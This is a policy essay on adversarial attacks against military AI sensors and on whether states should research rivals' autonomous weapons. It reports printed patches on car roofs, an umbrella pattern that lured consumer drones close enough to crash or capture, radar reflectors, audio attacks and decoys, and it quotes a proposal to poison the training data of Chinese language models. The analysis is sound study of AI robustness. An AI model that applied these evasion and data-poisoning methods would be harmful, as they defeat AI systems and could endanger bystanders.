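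A one-foot-wide reflector at the centre of each vehicle reduced the score from 57 to 32. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. The researchers still advised against using reflectors, because bright spots attract attention and the defender could retrain its model. Transmitters that send false echoes might hide objects from human analysts as well as from AI, but the attacker must track the radar accurately. An attacker who can hide objects this way has little reason to develop a signal that fools only the software.

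The next test used voice recognition software that correctly identified the speaker in 82% of Mandarin recordings. An adversarial attack, which adds static too faint for a listener to notice, reduced this to 70%. Plain white noise reduced it to 56%, and lowering the recording's sampling rate reduced it to 32%. Even a 10% cut in the sampling rate, which made no audible difference, seriously reduced accuracy.

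The comparison was somewhat unfair to the adversarial attack, which its inventors had designed to fool transcription software. It fooled the software perfectly when the researchers fed it in digitally, but failed over the air. Recordings sent over a real radio link were so noisy that the software could not transcribe even the unaltered ones. Zhang and colleagues noted that newer attacks on speaker recognition already worked over the air in quiet rooms, and thought this area was closer to practical use than image attacks.

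Each of these attacks affects only one kind of sensor. Printed patterns do not affect radar, for example, and radar reflectors do not affect microphones. If a defender combines sensors, the attacker must fool several at once and make the false readings agree about what is there and where. In the sea trials by Walter and colleagues, combining sensors stopped simple attacks much better than attacks that used several methods at once.

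RAND studied combined sensors by examining an accident rather than running its own experiment. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle with radar, lidar and a camera killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In the last 5.6 seconds before impact, the car's software changed its classification of the woman at least six times, discarding the record of her movement each time, and never determined that she was crossing the car's path.

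Two of the three sensor systems had failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote would also have failed. Zhang and colleagues recommended software that remembers each object and updates its estimate as new data arrive. An attacker who learned that a rival's weapon used a simple majority vote, or discarded an object's history as Uber's car did, would know that fooling the weapon for a moment might be enough.

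### Physical tests from 2025 and 2026

RAND's study is now four years old, and newer tests contradict part of it. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) describes printed patterns that worked from heights above RAND's limit of 100 feet. The patterns measured about 1.2 by 0.8 metres and lay on the roofs of three ordinary cars. One set of videos came from a building about 40 metres (130 feet) high and another from a drone at about 60 metres (200 feet).

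The detector's confidence that it was looking at a vehicle fell to between 20% and 34% of normal in the street and between 21% and 75% in the car park. Results were similar for moving and parked cars. The designers had varied the size and angle of the patterns while developing them, which probably explains much of the difference from RAND's results.

In digital tests, strips on the ground around a car reduced the detector's confidence by 86%, compared with 73% for a pattern on the roof. On the street, the roof pattern worked better because it moved with the car, while small errors in placing the strips or changes in the camera's angle spoiled their effect. A surrogate can therefore lead an attacker to choose the wrong design.

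This evidence has several weaknesses. The attackers had full knowledge of the old detector they targeted, YOLOv3. Lower confidence does not always mean that the software misses a car. In the digital tests, a random pattern on the roof reduced confidence by 29%, so some of the outdoor effect may have come simply from covering the roof. The table of field results cites a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues, so the videos may be no newer than RAND's.

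Shrestha and colleagues got results closer to RAND's. In simulation, their decal worked 69% of the time at heights of 19 to 30 metres, 18% at 30 to 40 metres and 4% at 50 to 63 metres. Its success rate also fell from 29% when the camera was almost directly overhead to zero when the camera was more than 60 degrees from vertical.

The researchers then put printed decals on two model vehicles and photographed them from distances scaled to the models' size. None of the 21 attacks within the simulated range of heights succeeded. With so few trials, the true success rate could still be as high as 13%. The simulation had predicted 12%, so the result neither confirms nor refutes the simulation. The researchers warn against treating the result as evidence about full-size vehicles outdoors.

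The most impressive physical test misled drones about distance instead of hiding anything from them. Xie and colleagues attacked drones that follow a person automatically. Such a drone judges its distance from the person by the size of the box its software draws around them, and flies closer when the box shrinks. The researchers printed a pattern on an umbrella that made the software draw the box around a small part of the pattern. The drone then moved in as if the person were walking away.

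The researchers bought three consumer drones and tested each in ten flights, without access to its software. A DJI Mini 4 Pro that started 12 metres away came within nine metres, close enough for a net gun, in 60% of flights, and within six metres in 30%. The two lighter drones, which follow people from about two metres away, crashed in 60% and 80% of flights.

Only one of the umbrellas worked on these drones. The researchers had designed its pattern using a surrogate called MixFormer. Of all their patterns, this one had transferred best to other models, though its average success rate on them was only 18%. In the version that worked, the pattern had come to resemble a standing person. So the surrogate did not need to match the target closely, but the researchers could not be sure which surrogate would work until they had tried several on the real drones.

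The umbrella also had an advantage over RAND's patterns. A pattern meant to hide something has to keep working through every change of view, but the umbrella drew the drone closer, where its camera recorded the pattern in more detail. In some versions, this strengthened the effect. The attack worked well at distances up to about 20 metres, but a military weapon might fly too fast for it or use other sensors. It is still the clearest recent demonstration that an attack prepared on surrogates can physically defeat drones whose software the attackers have never examined.

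Together, these tests cast doubt on RAND's 100-foot limit but support its broader conclusion about surveillance from high altitude. None involved a military system or showed a printed pattern working from hundreds of metres away.

### Decoys, boxes and painted trucks

China's army has had more success with older methods. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes a night exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert. The commander of the Red force had placed decoy guns across the range, along with "professional stand-ins" that imitated the signatures of troops and units. The opposing Blue force, relying on sensors and AI-assisted targeting, mistook them for real targets and fired on them. Its fire revealed where its own guns were, and it had lost more than half of its fire units by the time the controllers stopped the exercise.

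The decoys probably fooled people as well as software, so the exercise does not show a weakness specific to AI. Exercises are also partly scripted, and the explanation comes from the winning commander. But the exercise does show why decoys are easier to get right than hiding patterns. A hidden gun has to escape notice in nearly every frame, while a decoy only has to be convincing until someone shoots at it. If an army sets up nine convincing decoys for every real gun, an opponent who cannot tell them apart wastes nine shots in ten.

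Decoys can also defeat combined sensors, because a good one produces the same false reading on every sensor. Defense One found Chinese companies selling full-size inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts, and equipment that imitates the radar and heat signatures of real units. Deception is also becoming a primary task for uncrewed vehicles in the U.S. Army's new concept of operations, according to *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* (Trevithick, 2026).

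Eight US Marines evaded a detection system with even less equipment, according to *Four Battlegrounds*, a 2023 book by Paul Scharre, a former army ranger who writes about military technology. Engineers working for DARPA had spent six days training the system to detect people by filming Marines as they walked around. On the seventh day, all eight Marines reached it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed up as a fir tree.

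A human guard would have noticed Marines giggling under a cardboard box, but the software had learned to recognize people by how they look when walking. To evade it, the Marines needed only a rough idea of what it had learned and a chance to experiment, with no surrogate or mathematics. This is an anecdote about one prototype, and a detector trained on more varied footage might have caught them. It fits RAND's finding that crude changes can work better than calculated ones, though the Marines managed to hide themselves, whereas RAND's patterns had failed to hide a jeep.

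In the spring of 2026, Russian forces fighting in Ukraine began painting bold black and white stripes on trucks to confuse AI-guided drones. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL for *Zebra Trucks* that the stripes make a truck look unlike the images used to train the software. He thought the tactic might work better than many people realise, but that any one design would not work for long.

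Nobody has published a success rate for the stripes. Fast Company's *Russia is using a World War I camouflage design* (2026) reports that they do nothing against thermal cameras and make trucks easier for human pilots to spot. The added visibility is a serious drawback because most combat drones still have a human operator, according to Infobae's *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026). A truck driver who expects both autonomous and human-piloted drones would have to choose which to guard against.

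### Which attack research the results favour

These results favour research on deception over hiding, particularly on decoys that fool several sensors and the people who check the sensors' readings. But the evidence for decoys comes from exercises and war, and RAND never compared them with its printed patterns. A military could fill that gap cheaply by testing decoys, ordinary camouflage and calculated patterns against the same drones at the same heights.

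Calculated patterns deserve a smaller effort, aimed at weapons that come close and rely on one camera. The most promising approach is to exploit how such a weapon reacts to an error, as the umbrella attack did. Intelligence about the weapon's sensors, its altitude and its behaviour after it detects something would be more useful than a perfect copy of its model. In RAND's image test, complete knowledge of the model improved the attacker's result by ten percentage points. In the jeep test, the pattern lost almost all its effect when its scale was wrong.

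The success of simple methods also weakens the case for a large, secret programme of attack research. Armies can make decoys without knowing anything about a rival's neural networks. But they need research to learn whether a particular decoy still works on a particular weapon, and that research requires recovered equipment, realistic surrogates and a lot of outdoor testing.

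## The defensive case for finding a rival's weaknesses

Supporters of attack research don't need printed patterns to work well. They need rivals' weapons to have some weaknesses, even crude ones, and a reason to start looking before a war. The Defense Science Board and the writers who have made similar calls since rarely set out their argument step by step, but most of them rely on something like this:

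1. Rivals will field autonomous weapons.
2. Those weapons will have flaws that an opponent can exploit.
3. Finding the flaws takes years, so the work cannot wait for a war.
4. Knowing the flaws protects soldiers and civilians.
5. A state should therefore look for the flaws now.

### How well the premises hold up

The first premise already holds on a small scale, as Russia's V2U drones show. *The Case for Killer Robots* (Marks, 2020) gives several military reasons to expect more such weapons. An enemy can jam a control signal or trace it back to the operator. Radio barely travels through water, so an underwater drone often has to operate without human control. When two swarms of drones fight, each machine may have to react within milliseconds, which no human can do. Marks, an engineer who has done research for the US military, wants America to build such weapons, but the same reasons apply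 to its rivals.

Bogosian, a former artillery soldier who opposes a ban on autonomous weapons, gives grounds to doubt the second premise in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Bogosian argues that armed forces harden their equipment well, and that a machine able to replace a soldier would probably be as suspicious of strange orders as a soldier is. This is a fair point about hacking, but hardening a computer against intruders does not protect it from a decoy, which reaches the weapon through its own camera. KataGo was also far better than any human at Go and still lost to the ring attack, so skill does not guarantee resistance to deception. The second premise is sound if exploiting a flaw includes using decoys and disguises, but weaker if it depends on calculated patterns, given how RAND's patterns performed on the jeep.

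The third premise is the weakest as worded. The Marines who evaded DARPA's detector needed only a day, and Russian troops began painting stripes on their trucks during a war. But it takes years to build the capacity to search for weaknesses, which means training specialists, setting up test ranges and working out how to get new findings to the troops.

The US Navy's experience with its own equipment suggests how slow this can be. The Navy moved some mine-hunting underwater drones to new waters, where their image software began raising false alarms. According to the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a technology company would have quickly retrained the model and sent out an update. The Navy's process involved flying hard drives from place to place and took six months. The Navy owned these drones and could inspect them whenever it liked. Without preparation, it would probably need longer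 to work out why a foreign drone fails and to equip thousands of units to exploit the weakness.

A better third premise is that a state cannot quickly build the ability to find flaws once a war has started, though it may find many particular flaws then. With this premise, the argument supports spending peacetime money on people and test ranges before a stockpile of attacks, any of which a software update might make useless.

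The fourth premise holds only if the knowledge reaches the people at risk instead of staying in a classified file. Suppose researchers learned that a certain drone loses track of vehicles that stop in shade. Drivers could start stopping in shade the same day, without new equipment. If the drone tended to mistake ambulances for army trucks, hospitals could change the ambulances' routes or markings.

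So the conclusion follows, but the argument does not show how much a state should spend, since the Board accepted that existing defences might be adequate against some autonomous threats. It also leaves out the downsides of the research, including the risk of contributing to an arms race.

### From studying weaknesses to fielding attacks

The last of the five steps is to look for flaws, but the Board also wanted the United States to prepare to exploit them. Some later writers are more ambitious. In March 2025, Chuck de Caro, a former information-warfare researcher for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, called in C4ISRNET for an American doctrine of AI countermeasures against China. He bases the idea on chaff, the foil strips that Allied aircraft dropped in the Second World War to swamp German radar with false echoes.

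De Caro proposes four approaches. The first is to pollute the data that Chinese language models learn from, for example by naming a new fighter after a celebrity so that searches for it return masses of irrelevant material. The second relies on Conway's law, the idea that an organisation's software mirrors the way its members communicate. An expert on Chinese military culture would lead a team that imitates how the Chinese military communicates, to find the faults this produces in its software. The third is to exploit the biases of China's leaders, such as Xi Jinping's hurry to modernise the army, and the fourth is to burn out computer chips with microwaves.

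Only the proposal based on Conway's law is mainly a way of studying a rival. The United States could rename its aircraft without knowing anything about Chinese software, though it would struggle to tell whether this had worked. Microwaves damage electronics regardless of which model the chips are running. De Caro supports these ideas with historical analogies but offers no tests of them.

Fielding an attack is harder to justify than researching one. The attack has to work on the weapon as the rival deploys it, and work better than guns, nets or ordinary decoys. It must not make the deceived weapon more dangerous to bystanders. The state must also gain more by leaving the flaw unfixed than by helping to fix it, which is doubtful if its own weapons have the same flaw.

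### Flaws that both sides share

Engineers in rival countries read the same research and often start from the same public datasets and ready-made models, so an attack that works on a foreign drone may also work on one's own. Pentagon officials made this point at a special operations conference in 2019, where Nick Wager of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency said autonomy is an Achilles' heel for both sides (Breaking Defense, 2019, *Attacking Artificial Intelligence: How To Trick The Enemy*). Another speaker, Shane Shaneman of Carnegie Mellon University, warned that complex machines give attackers more openings. An F-16 fighter's engine has some 5,000 sensors, he said, and each could be an entry point for false data.

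On this view, studying a rival's weapons also helps a military find flaws in its own. The benefit could be large because one flaw can affect an entire fleet. In *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage*, a 2018 paper for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Eckersley warned that an attacker who seizes control of one drone may be able to seize every drone running the same code.

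However, rivals' systems may not be very similar. The US Army War College's *Constraint Breeds Lethality* identifies three models of military AI adoption in the Russia-Ukraine war. Each accepts different trade-offs, and the strengths of one exploit the weaknesses of another. If so, the most useful flaws in a rival's forces may be those that a state's own forces don't share.

Both views can be right, since armies that organise their AI differently may still use similar image software. Experiments suggest that flaws carry over unevenly between systems. For example, the program trained to beat KataGo seldom beat other superhuman Go programs. A military that finds a flaw in a rival's weapon therefore has good reason to check its own weapons for it, though the finding is weak evidence that they share it.

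A shared flaw also creates a conflict between attack and defence. To protect its own drones, a military has to tell the engineers who maintain them about the flaw, and possibly contractors and allies too. Each person who knows makes it harder to keep the flaw secret for use against the rival. Information about flaws is difficult to share even without this conflict. Experts discussed the barriers to sharing accurate information about AI vulnerabilities at a workshop reported on by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2023).

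The US government already faces this choice with ordinary software. It uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a product's maker about a flaw or keep it secret. Eckersley wanted the process to give more weight to defence, and he wanted militaries to share research on making AI robust, even with rivals. He argued that the United States would be worse off in peacetime if Russia deployed autonomous weapons that reacted unpredictably to unfamiliar situations.

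This is a good reason to share ways of preventing accidents, but a weaker reason to tell a rival which decoys fool its drones, because that would make the drones deadlier in a war. The two kinds of knowledge overlap, however. A technique that stops a weapon from reacting wildly to an unfamiliar object may also help it recognize a disguised target, so a state would have to decide case by case what to share.

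The claim that rivals' weapons share flaws with a state's own supports studying those weapons, as long as the state promptly gives the results to its own engineers. It counts against fielding secret attacks, because a state that hides a shared flaw from its engineers loses the protection that was supposed to justify the research.

### Whether countermeasures cost less than weapons

A small or middling power may hope to blunt weapons that it cannot afford to match. An essay in The Forge, an Australian Defence website, makes this argument for Australia. It contrasts an Australian technology fund of $0.5 billion over ten years with pledged American military spending of $0.8 billion to $2.5 billion a year on AI research, and $0.3 billion to $1.6 billion in China. (The essay also gives much larger figures for AI spending, apparently because it confuses them with total defence budgets.)

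The essay proposes two stopgaps. The first, a "data desert", would use jamming, false signals, radio silence and a smaller online presence to deprive a rival's AI of information. The second, "inverse logic", would confuse the AI with behaviour it has no reason to expect, such as false fleet movements or drones that fly like flocks of birds. The essay calls both low-cost and ready to use, but gives no prices or test results. It also concedes that a full programme to counter AI would need the same resources as developing AI, and probably as much time.

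That concession undermines the cost argument for an ambitious programme. Zhang and colleagues weaken the argument further by pointing to established techniques that can cost less than adversarial attacks.

A countermeasure also costs less per vehicle when an army can use it more widely. Suppose, with invented figures, that research on one type of drone costs $20 million and produces a disguise costing $100 per truck. The total cost per truck is $2,100 for an army with 10,000 trucks and $20,100 for an army with 1,000. If the disguise reduces the chance of losing a $200,000 truck by five percentage points, it saves $10,000 per truck on average, before counting the crew's lives. The research pays for itself in the larger army but not in the smaller one, which weakens an argument aimed at smaller powers.

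The same calculation shows why the price of the rival's weapon is a poor benchmark for judging the cost of a defense. A $2,100 disguise costs more than most first-person-view drones, but its buyer wants to protect the truck and the people inside.

The Atlantic Council notes that low-cost weapons are hard to shield or otherwise protect because protection adds expense and weight and reduces endurance. This helps the defender against cheap drones. A drone that costs a few hundred dollars, for example, is unlikely to carry radar to check its camera's images. But jamming communications works only on machines that communicate, and sending deceptive signals requires detailed knowledge of how the rival's equipment transmits. Lasers are cheap to fire but need a lot of power and perform badly in rain and fog.

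Cost is therefore a good argument for decoys and other simple deception, and for enough research to find out which ones work. Small powers could get more for their money by sharing test results with allies, at some risk to secrecy. The case for attacks on one particular model is much weaker unless many units would use them and they would stay useful long enough to justify the cost.

### Whether doubt deters

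Some advocates want to weaken a rival's confidence in its weapons. The Forge, for example, proposes making Australia's rivals question whether their AI is reliable. A government that expects its drones to fail may decide not to start a war with them.

A simple model shows when this could work. Let p be the rival's estimate of the chance that an attack succeeds, G what it would gain from success and L what it would lose from failure. Attacking looks worthwhile when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, or equivalently when

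p > L / (G + L)

Suppose a rival would lose three times as much from a failed attack as it would gain from a successful one. It would then attack only if it thought the chance of success was above 75%, so doubts that reduced its estimate from 90% to 60% would deter it. If it would instead gain three times as much from success as it would lose from failure, the threshold would be 25%, and the same doubts would not deter it.

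Doubt is therefore most likely to deter a surprise attack that depends on autonomous weapons, where failure could be disastrous for the attacker. It would do little to stop the everyday use of cheap drones in a war that has already begun, because a commander who expects half of them to miss can send twice as many.

Marks uses a historical example to argue that fear of a technology can deter a rival. Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative aimed to shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles using equipment in space. Marks writes that it worried the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev so much that he offered major concessions in 1986 to have it stopped. Marks also credits the programme with helping to bring down the Soviet Union, a much more disputed claim. The programme never produced a working shield, so the example suggests that a rival may react to a countermeasure long before anyone has shown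 that it works. But the two sides reached no agreement at the 1986 summit, and the fear Marks describes was partly a fear of being outspent.

Secrecy creates a further difficulty, because a flaw cannot weaken a rival's confidence if the rival has never heard of it, and once the rival learns the details it can start fixing it. A state could try to get around this by publicising its research programme while keeping the methods secret, or by letting a rival see an exercise in which decoys defeat an unnamed drone. The effect would probably be modest, since any competent military already knows from published research that AI can fail. Neither Marks nor The Forge offers an example of a state that held back an autonomous weapon because it doubted the weapon would work.

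Deterrence therefore adds little to the case for studying weaknesses in private. It could justify demonstrating or fielding an attack, but only if the rival has a lot to lose from failure and its doubts make it cautious. In a crisis, those doubts might make it less cautious.

### Whether disabling machines spares people

Attacking software seems more humane than bombing. Mike Kramer, a former Marine who worked on technology strategy at the Pentagon, told the 2019 conference that American forces should be "attacking the autonomy, not just the platform", according to Breaking Defense. Jamming and deception could stop a robotic tank without a shot. The Atlantic Council notes that electronic warfare can have reversible, nonlethal effects. Bogosian argues that one country can compensate another for lost machines, but nothing can make up for lost soldiers.

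However, an uncrewed weapon has nobody on board who could be killed when it is shot down. Shooting it down can also save the people it was about to attack, just as deceiving it can. Deception has a humanitarian advantage only where shooting would hurt someone, as it might over a city, or where the defenders lack the guns and missiles to stop every drone. Deception may also remove the need to bomb the people who launch the drones.

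Deceiving a drone carries a risk that destroying it mostly avoids, because a deceived drone still has its explosives. If a disguise hides a truck from it, the drone may go on searching and attack a bus instead. A decoy draws the drone towards a place the defender chooses, which is safer as long as that place is well away from civilians. The Forge warns that AI might respond to bizarre inputs with aggressive, high-risk behaviour. The essay gives no example of this, but few people outside the manufacturer would know how a particular weapon responds to such inputs.

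A doctrine of countermeasures can also include killing people. In C4ISRNET, de Caro argues that the people who develop a technology become strategic targets when it threatens a country's existence. He cites the 1943 raid by 596 British bombers on the German rocket scientists at Peenemünde and the killing of five Iranian nuclear scientists, and suggests that countries might respond to advances in AI in a similar way. He also proposes targeting the cooling and power supply of data centres, on which civilians may depend too.

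Supporters can reply that these objections apply only to particular attacks. An attack that makes a drone land, or fly into an empty field, is better than one that leaves it looking for another target. Researchers have to observe what the weapon does after it makes a mistake to tell these attacks apart, and this is a strong humanitarian reason for studying rivals' weapons. A military should not justify fielding an attack on humanitarian grounds until it has some evidence of where the deceived weapon will go.

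### Insurance against broken treaties

Countries may agree to ban or restrict autonomous weapons, and some may cheat. Marks argues that treaties help but restrain only countries that keep their word. He points out that Saddam Hussein and Bashar al-Assad used chemical weapons even though most of the world has renounced them. Bogosian reads the research as showing that arms control works only for weapons that are not vital to national security.

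Marks concludes that America must keep building autonomous weapons, but research on countermeasures might make it easier to sign a treaty banning them. A government has less to fear from giving up its own weapons if it can defend against those of a country that cheats. The Chemical Weapons Convention already bans chemical weapons while permitting research on protection against them.

The insurance may fail when a state needs it most, because a country that breaks a treaty will try to hide its weapons. Its opponents will then have no captured examples and little intelligence from which to build a surrogate. Guns, nets, jammers and decoys that fool several kinds of sensor would be better insurance than an attack designed for a particular model, because they do not depend on detailed knowledge of the weapon. Marks mentions that chicken wire can contain a swarm of tiny drones.

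The research could also weaken the treaty it is supposed to back up. A realistic surrogate for a banned weapon is nearly a banned weapon itself, and foreign inspectors may not believe that a laboratory uses it only for tests. Removing the explosives and limiting copies would help, but would not show inspectors what the software could do in a real weapon. The insurance claim therefore supports general defences and a small, declared research programme, but gives little support to stockpiling attacks.

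### Whether testing one's own systems would be enough

A state could avoid many of these difficulties by working only on its own systems. In the most cautious version of this approach, Eckersley advised militaries to keep machine learning away from any task in which an enemy can influence its inputs, at least until researchers understand attacks better. That would rule out its use in choosing targets and in most command and intelligence work. He recommended using AI for logistics, maintenance and defensive cybersecurity instead.

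Following this advice would leave a military with fewer weaknesses of its own, but an enemy can interfere with logistics too. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes how the Russian hacking group Sandworm studied Ukraine's power grid and then used the grid's own management software to cut the electricity, while the operators' screens showed nothing obviously wrong. According to the commentary, AI in American defence logistics is largely undefended against the same approach. Eckersley's advice also wouldn't protect soldiers from a rival that ignored it, as Russia has with the V2U.

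Most militaries will not follow it, so testing matters more. A military that tests its own drone can see all of the model's weights, repeat an attack thousands of times and repair the flaws it finds. With a rival's drone, it can seldom see the weights or repeat an attack that often, and it has no wish to repair the flaws. The National Academies recommended adding attacks on the AI itself to the US Air Force's usual cybersecurity tests. They wrote that strong cyber defence is the first line of protection against probably most attacks on AI.

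Several writers on countering AI mainly have this kind of work in mind. Jennifer Ewbank, who led the CIA's digital transformation, argues in *Counter-AI May Be the Most Important AI Battlefront* (The Cipher Brief) for building security into AI from the start. The offensive capabilities she calls for are red teams that attack an organisation's own systems. Comiter's report for the Belfer Center proposed compliance programmes to protect AI from attack. In *Counter-AI Offensive Tools and Techniques*, a review of the field for a Pentagon information centre, Payne, Friar and Smedley (2024) concluded that defensive AI tools were the best answer to offensive ones.

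Testing cannot cover every situation. Marks explains that the number of situations can grow exponentially as a system becomes more complex. If a weapon has three functions that can each meet 1,000 situations, and it uses them one at a time, testers have 3,000 cases to check. If all three work together and affect each other, there are a billion combinations. Marks therefore prefers weapons with narrow tasks. Testers also need to know which cases a rival is likely to exploit, so they have to study how the rival attacks. This requires intelligence about its decoys, jammers and hackers, but no attack research on its autonomous weapons.

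The two kinds of work protect against different things:

| Aim | Testing one's own systems | Studying a rival's weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing one's own weapons | Provides most of the benefit | Helps only where both sides share a flaw |
| Choosing decoys and camouflage | Suggests what might work | Shows what works on a particular weapon |
| Warning troops and civilians | Gives general advice about how AI fails | Shows what the weapon can see and how it behaves |
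| Training against a realistic enemy | Provides a generic opponent | Provides one that resembles the rival |

Shared flaws are a better reason to test one's own systems than to study a rival's. If a rival's drone closely resembles its own, a military can find most of the common flaws at home, where it has full access. Flaws in a very different drone reveal little about its own. Studying the rival's drone helps a military fix its own most when the two are partly similar and the foreign one leads researchers to a fault they would not have thought to look for.

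A country with many autonomous systems would therefore get most of the benefit for its own machines by testing them itself, with less risk of alarming anyone. Those tests would do much less for the people whom a rival's weapons attack, who are the subject of the fourth premise. An infantry unit needs to know how high the enemy's drone flies, whether it detects heat and what it does after losing a target. The unit cannot learn this from tests on an American drone, though such tests can help researchers decide which disguises to try first.

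RAND's tests suggest that militaries can fill that gap without a complete copy of the rival's software. Recovered wreckage, footage of attacks and a few captured drones could supply much of what troops need. This matters most to countries like Australia, which have few autonomous weapons to test but might have to fight a rival that has many.

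## How rivals adapt once a weakness is exploited

What a military learns about a rival's drone stays true only until the rival changes the drone. Exploiting a weakness makes a change more likely, because each time a drone misses, the rival has a reason to look for the cause. The value of attack research therefore depends on how often an attack works before the rival fixes the flaw, and on what the rival builds in response.

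### The cycle of attack and repair

According to Zhang and colleagues, a military whose AI is under attack has to notice the attack, develop a response and deploy it. They estimate that developing a software patch, another countermeasure or new tactics takes days to weeks, and that deployment takes hours for a patch but weeks if people have to be trained to work differently. They give no figure for the time needed to notice an attack, which they call "highly variable" because it depends on luck, how often people check the AI's output and statistical alarms.

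These estimates are for a military that can update its software quickly. The US Navy needed six months to update its mine-hunting drones, so some armed forces would be much slower.

Retraining nearly reversed the effect of an attack in RAND's simulated radar test. Reflectors on vehicles reduced a detection model's score from 57% to 32%, and retraining the model on images that included the reflectors raised it to 56%. But the researchers knew exactly what the attack looked like, and the reflector was always the same size and in the same place. They expected a large enough reflector to hide everything near it. Retraining can teach a model to interpret a confusing image, but it cannot restore information that never reached the sensor. It may also stop only the version of the attack used in training, as KataGo's developers found.

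A military can also misdiagnose the problem. By the late summer of 1944, the radar in some British night fighters suffered so much interference over enemy territory that the Royal Air Force (RAF) believed the Germans were jamming it. Retuning the sets to another frequency did not help, because the Germans were not jamming them. The Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 28* (2003) notes that this radar was especially vulnerable to the metal foil that British bombers dropped to confuse German radar, so the foil was probably causing the interference.

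Failures are even harder to diagnose when an autonomous weapon has no radio link. It sends back no pictures of its last seconds, and the wreckage usually lies on the enemy's side of the front. Unless another drone is watching, the weapon's owner may not learn that it hit a decoy.

A military could speed up the repair by preparing a replacement model in advance. Zhang and colleagues tried dividing the training data among three models, so that a military could deploy one and keep two in reserve. Each of the three was easier to fool than a single model trained on all the data, with an accuracy of only 10% to 12% under a black-box attack, compared with 18% for the single model.

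### Why states hold attacks back

A simple model shows how quickly an attack can use itself up. Suppose each use succeeds with probability s and reveals the attack to the rival with probability q. Once the rival knows, it repairs the flaw and the attack never works again. Let E be the expected number of successes. The first use brings s successes on average, and with probability 1 − q the attacker is then back where it started, so

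E = s + (1 − q)E, which gives E = s/q

If s is 0.8 and q is 0.25, the attacker can expect to use the attack four times and succeed 3.2 times. Raising s to 0.9 would increase the expected number of successes only to 3.6, whereas halving q would double it to 6.4. An attack that looks like an ordinary malfunction can therefore be worth more than one that works almost every time but is obvious.

The model also explains why states hoard attacks. Each use gains s successes on average, but has a chance q of ending a series of future uses that would have brought s/q successes. The average loss is therefore q × s/q = s, the same as the gain, so a government that expects more important targets in a future war has a reason to wait.

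Waiting is also risky, because a routine software update might remove the flaw by accident. Using the attack now makes sense when today's target is worth more than the value of a later target multiplied by the chance that the flaw survives until the war. If updates had a 10% chance of removing the flaw each month, it would have a 28% chance of surviving for a year, and waiting that long would make sense only if the later target were at least three and a half times as valuable. Saving an attack therefore makes more sense for flaws in the physics of a sensor than for flaws in software that changes every few weeks.

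In the simple model, repairs are instant, and this assumption matters a great deal in a large war. If a rival needs 14 days to repair a flaw and the attacker exploits it ten times a day with an 80% success rate, the attack succeeds 112 times before the repair, compared with 3.2 times in the simple model. An attacker therefore gains most by using a new attack on a large scale from the start.

Adaptation can also be gradual. Ukraine's guided GMLRS rockets hit their targets 70% of the time in 2022, 30% in 2023 and 2024, and about 8% in 2025 as Russian forces adapted. Euromaidan Press' *Only 10% of Ukraine's deep strikes hit their targets* takes these figures from the British think tank RUSI. A weapon may still be worth firing as its success rate falls, but its users need to fire many more to get the same result.

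### Britain's foil strips

In 1943, Britain had to decide when to reveal an attack on German radar. Its scientists had found that a bundle of 2,000 foil strips, codenamed Window, looked like a heavy bomber on radar. Bomber Command was losing about 5% of its aircraft on each raid, or about 260 airmen in a raid by 750 bombers. Yet the government argued for a year about whether to use the strips.

The main objection to using metallised strips was that Germany would copy them. In memoirs serialised in 1950 and reproduced in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, Winston Churchill recalled that Fighter Command, which defended Britain against bombers, wanted to keep the strips secret until it had a countermeasure. In a memoir excerpted in Spartacus Educational's *Metallised Strips*, Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, also called the danger to Britain's own defences the main objection.

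The risk that a rival will copy the attack is a different reason for hoarding from the one in the model, where the attacker loses only future successes. If C is the harm that a rival could do with a copy, and v is the value of each success, the attack is worth using when v × s/q is greater than C. C fell as Germany's bomber force declined and Fighter Command received evidence that an improved night-fighter radar could distinguish aircraft from foil. Churchill called the commanders together on 22 June 1943 to decide whether to use the foil strips, and the RAF first dropped them over Hamburg on the night of 24 July.

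German searchlights waved aimlessly, and fighter controllers could not tell which echoes were real. The RAF lost 12 aircraft, or 1.5% of the force. At the earlier rate it would have lost about 40, so the strips may have saved 28 bombers and nearly 200 airmen in one night.

The advantage faded quickly. The RAF lost 17 and 27 aircraft in its next two large raids on Hamburg. German operators learned to tell bombers from foil by their speed. Controllers directed each fighter less closely and instead broadcast a running commentary on the bombers' height, direction and likely target, leaving pilots to do more of the searching themselves. In August the RAF lost 40 of 600 aircraft over Peenemünde. Between November 1943 and March 1944, it lost about 600 aircraft in some 10,000 sorties in the campaign against Berlin, a loss rate of 6%.

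These raids differed in distance, target and weather, so the loss rates do not isolate the foil's effect. It evidently kept some value, since the RAF kept dropping it until the end of the war. In his official despatch, Harris wrote that losses fell sharply after each new countermeasure and rose again as the Germans found antidotes. The historian Alfred Price estimates that the whole jamming effort saved about 1,000 bombers and 7,000 airmen, according to the Royal Air Force Historical Society. Most of that benefit came from a stream of new methods, including the foil.

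Keeping the radar-jamming strips secret for a year probably protected Britain less than its leaders hoped. Germany had already considered using such strips but held back for fear that Britain would copy them, according to the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window*. British use could therefore teach the Germans little about how the strips worked, though it did remove their reason for holding back. Using the strips earlier would have saved lives, but nobody can say how many, because Germany would also have started to recover earlier.

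When foil confused the controllers on the ground, Germany left more decisions to the pilots in the air. Drone makers in Ukraine have similarly responded to jamming by leaving more decisions to software.

### Jamming and its answers in Ukraine

A jammer can drown out a first-person-view drone's commands or video, or block the satellite signals the drone uses to navigate. *Lessons from the Jungle for the Zoo* (Sweijs, Tenenbaum and Feldhusen, 2026) draws on meetings with 28 officers, officials and others in Kyiv in autumn 2025. Soldiers had begun saying that "GPS is dead" in contested areas. A front-line operator recalled losing 15 Mavic reconnaissance drones in one day. Transmitting also reveals the sender's position.

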